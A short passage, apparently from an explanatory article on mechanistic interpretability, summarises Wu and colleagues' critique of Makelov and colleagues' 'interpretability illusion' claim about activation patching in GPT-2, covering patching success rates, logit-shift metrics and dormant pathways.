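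Wu and colleagues' criticism of the evidence from real models is stronger. Patching the directions found in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted answer in only 0% to 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of them. They take this to mean that the search found no relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues relied instead on the average shift in the logits, which can be large even when few answers change.

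Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that the effects of intervening on such directions are facts about the network. Whether these effects matter depends on what researchers mean by "separate". If an intervention on A changes behaviour B through a dormant pathway, A and B are not functionally separate under that intervention, but the change isn't evidence that they share mechanisms in ordinary use. Measuring the dormant component on ordinary prompts can distinguish the two claims. In the example, y is 1 whether or not A is present, so the network cannot be using y to represent A.
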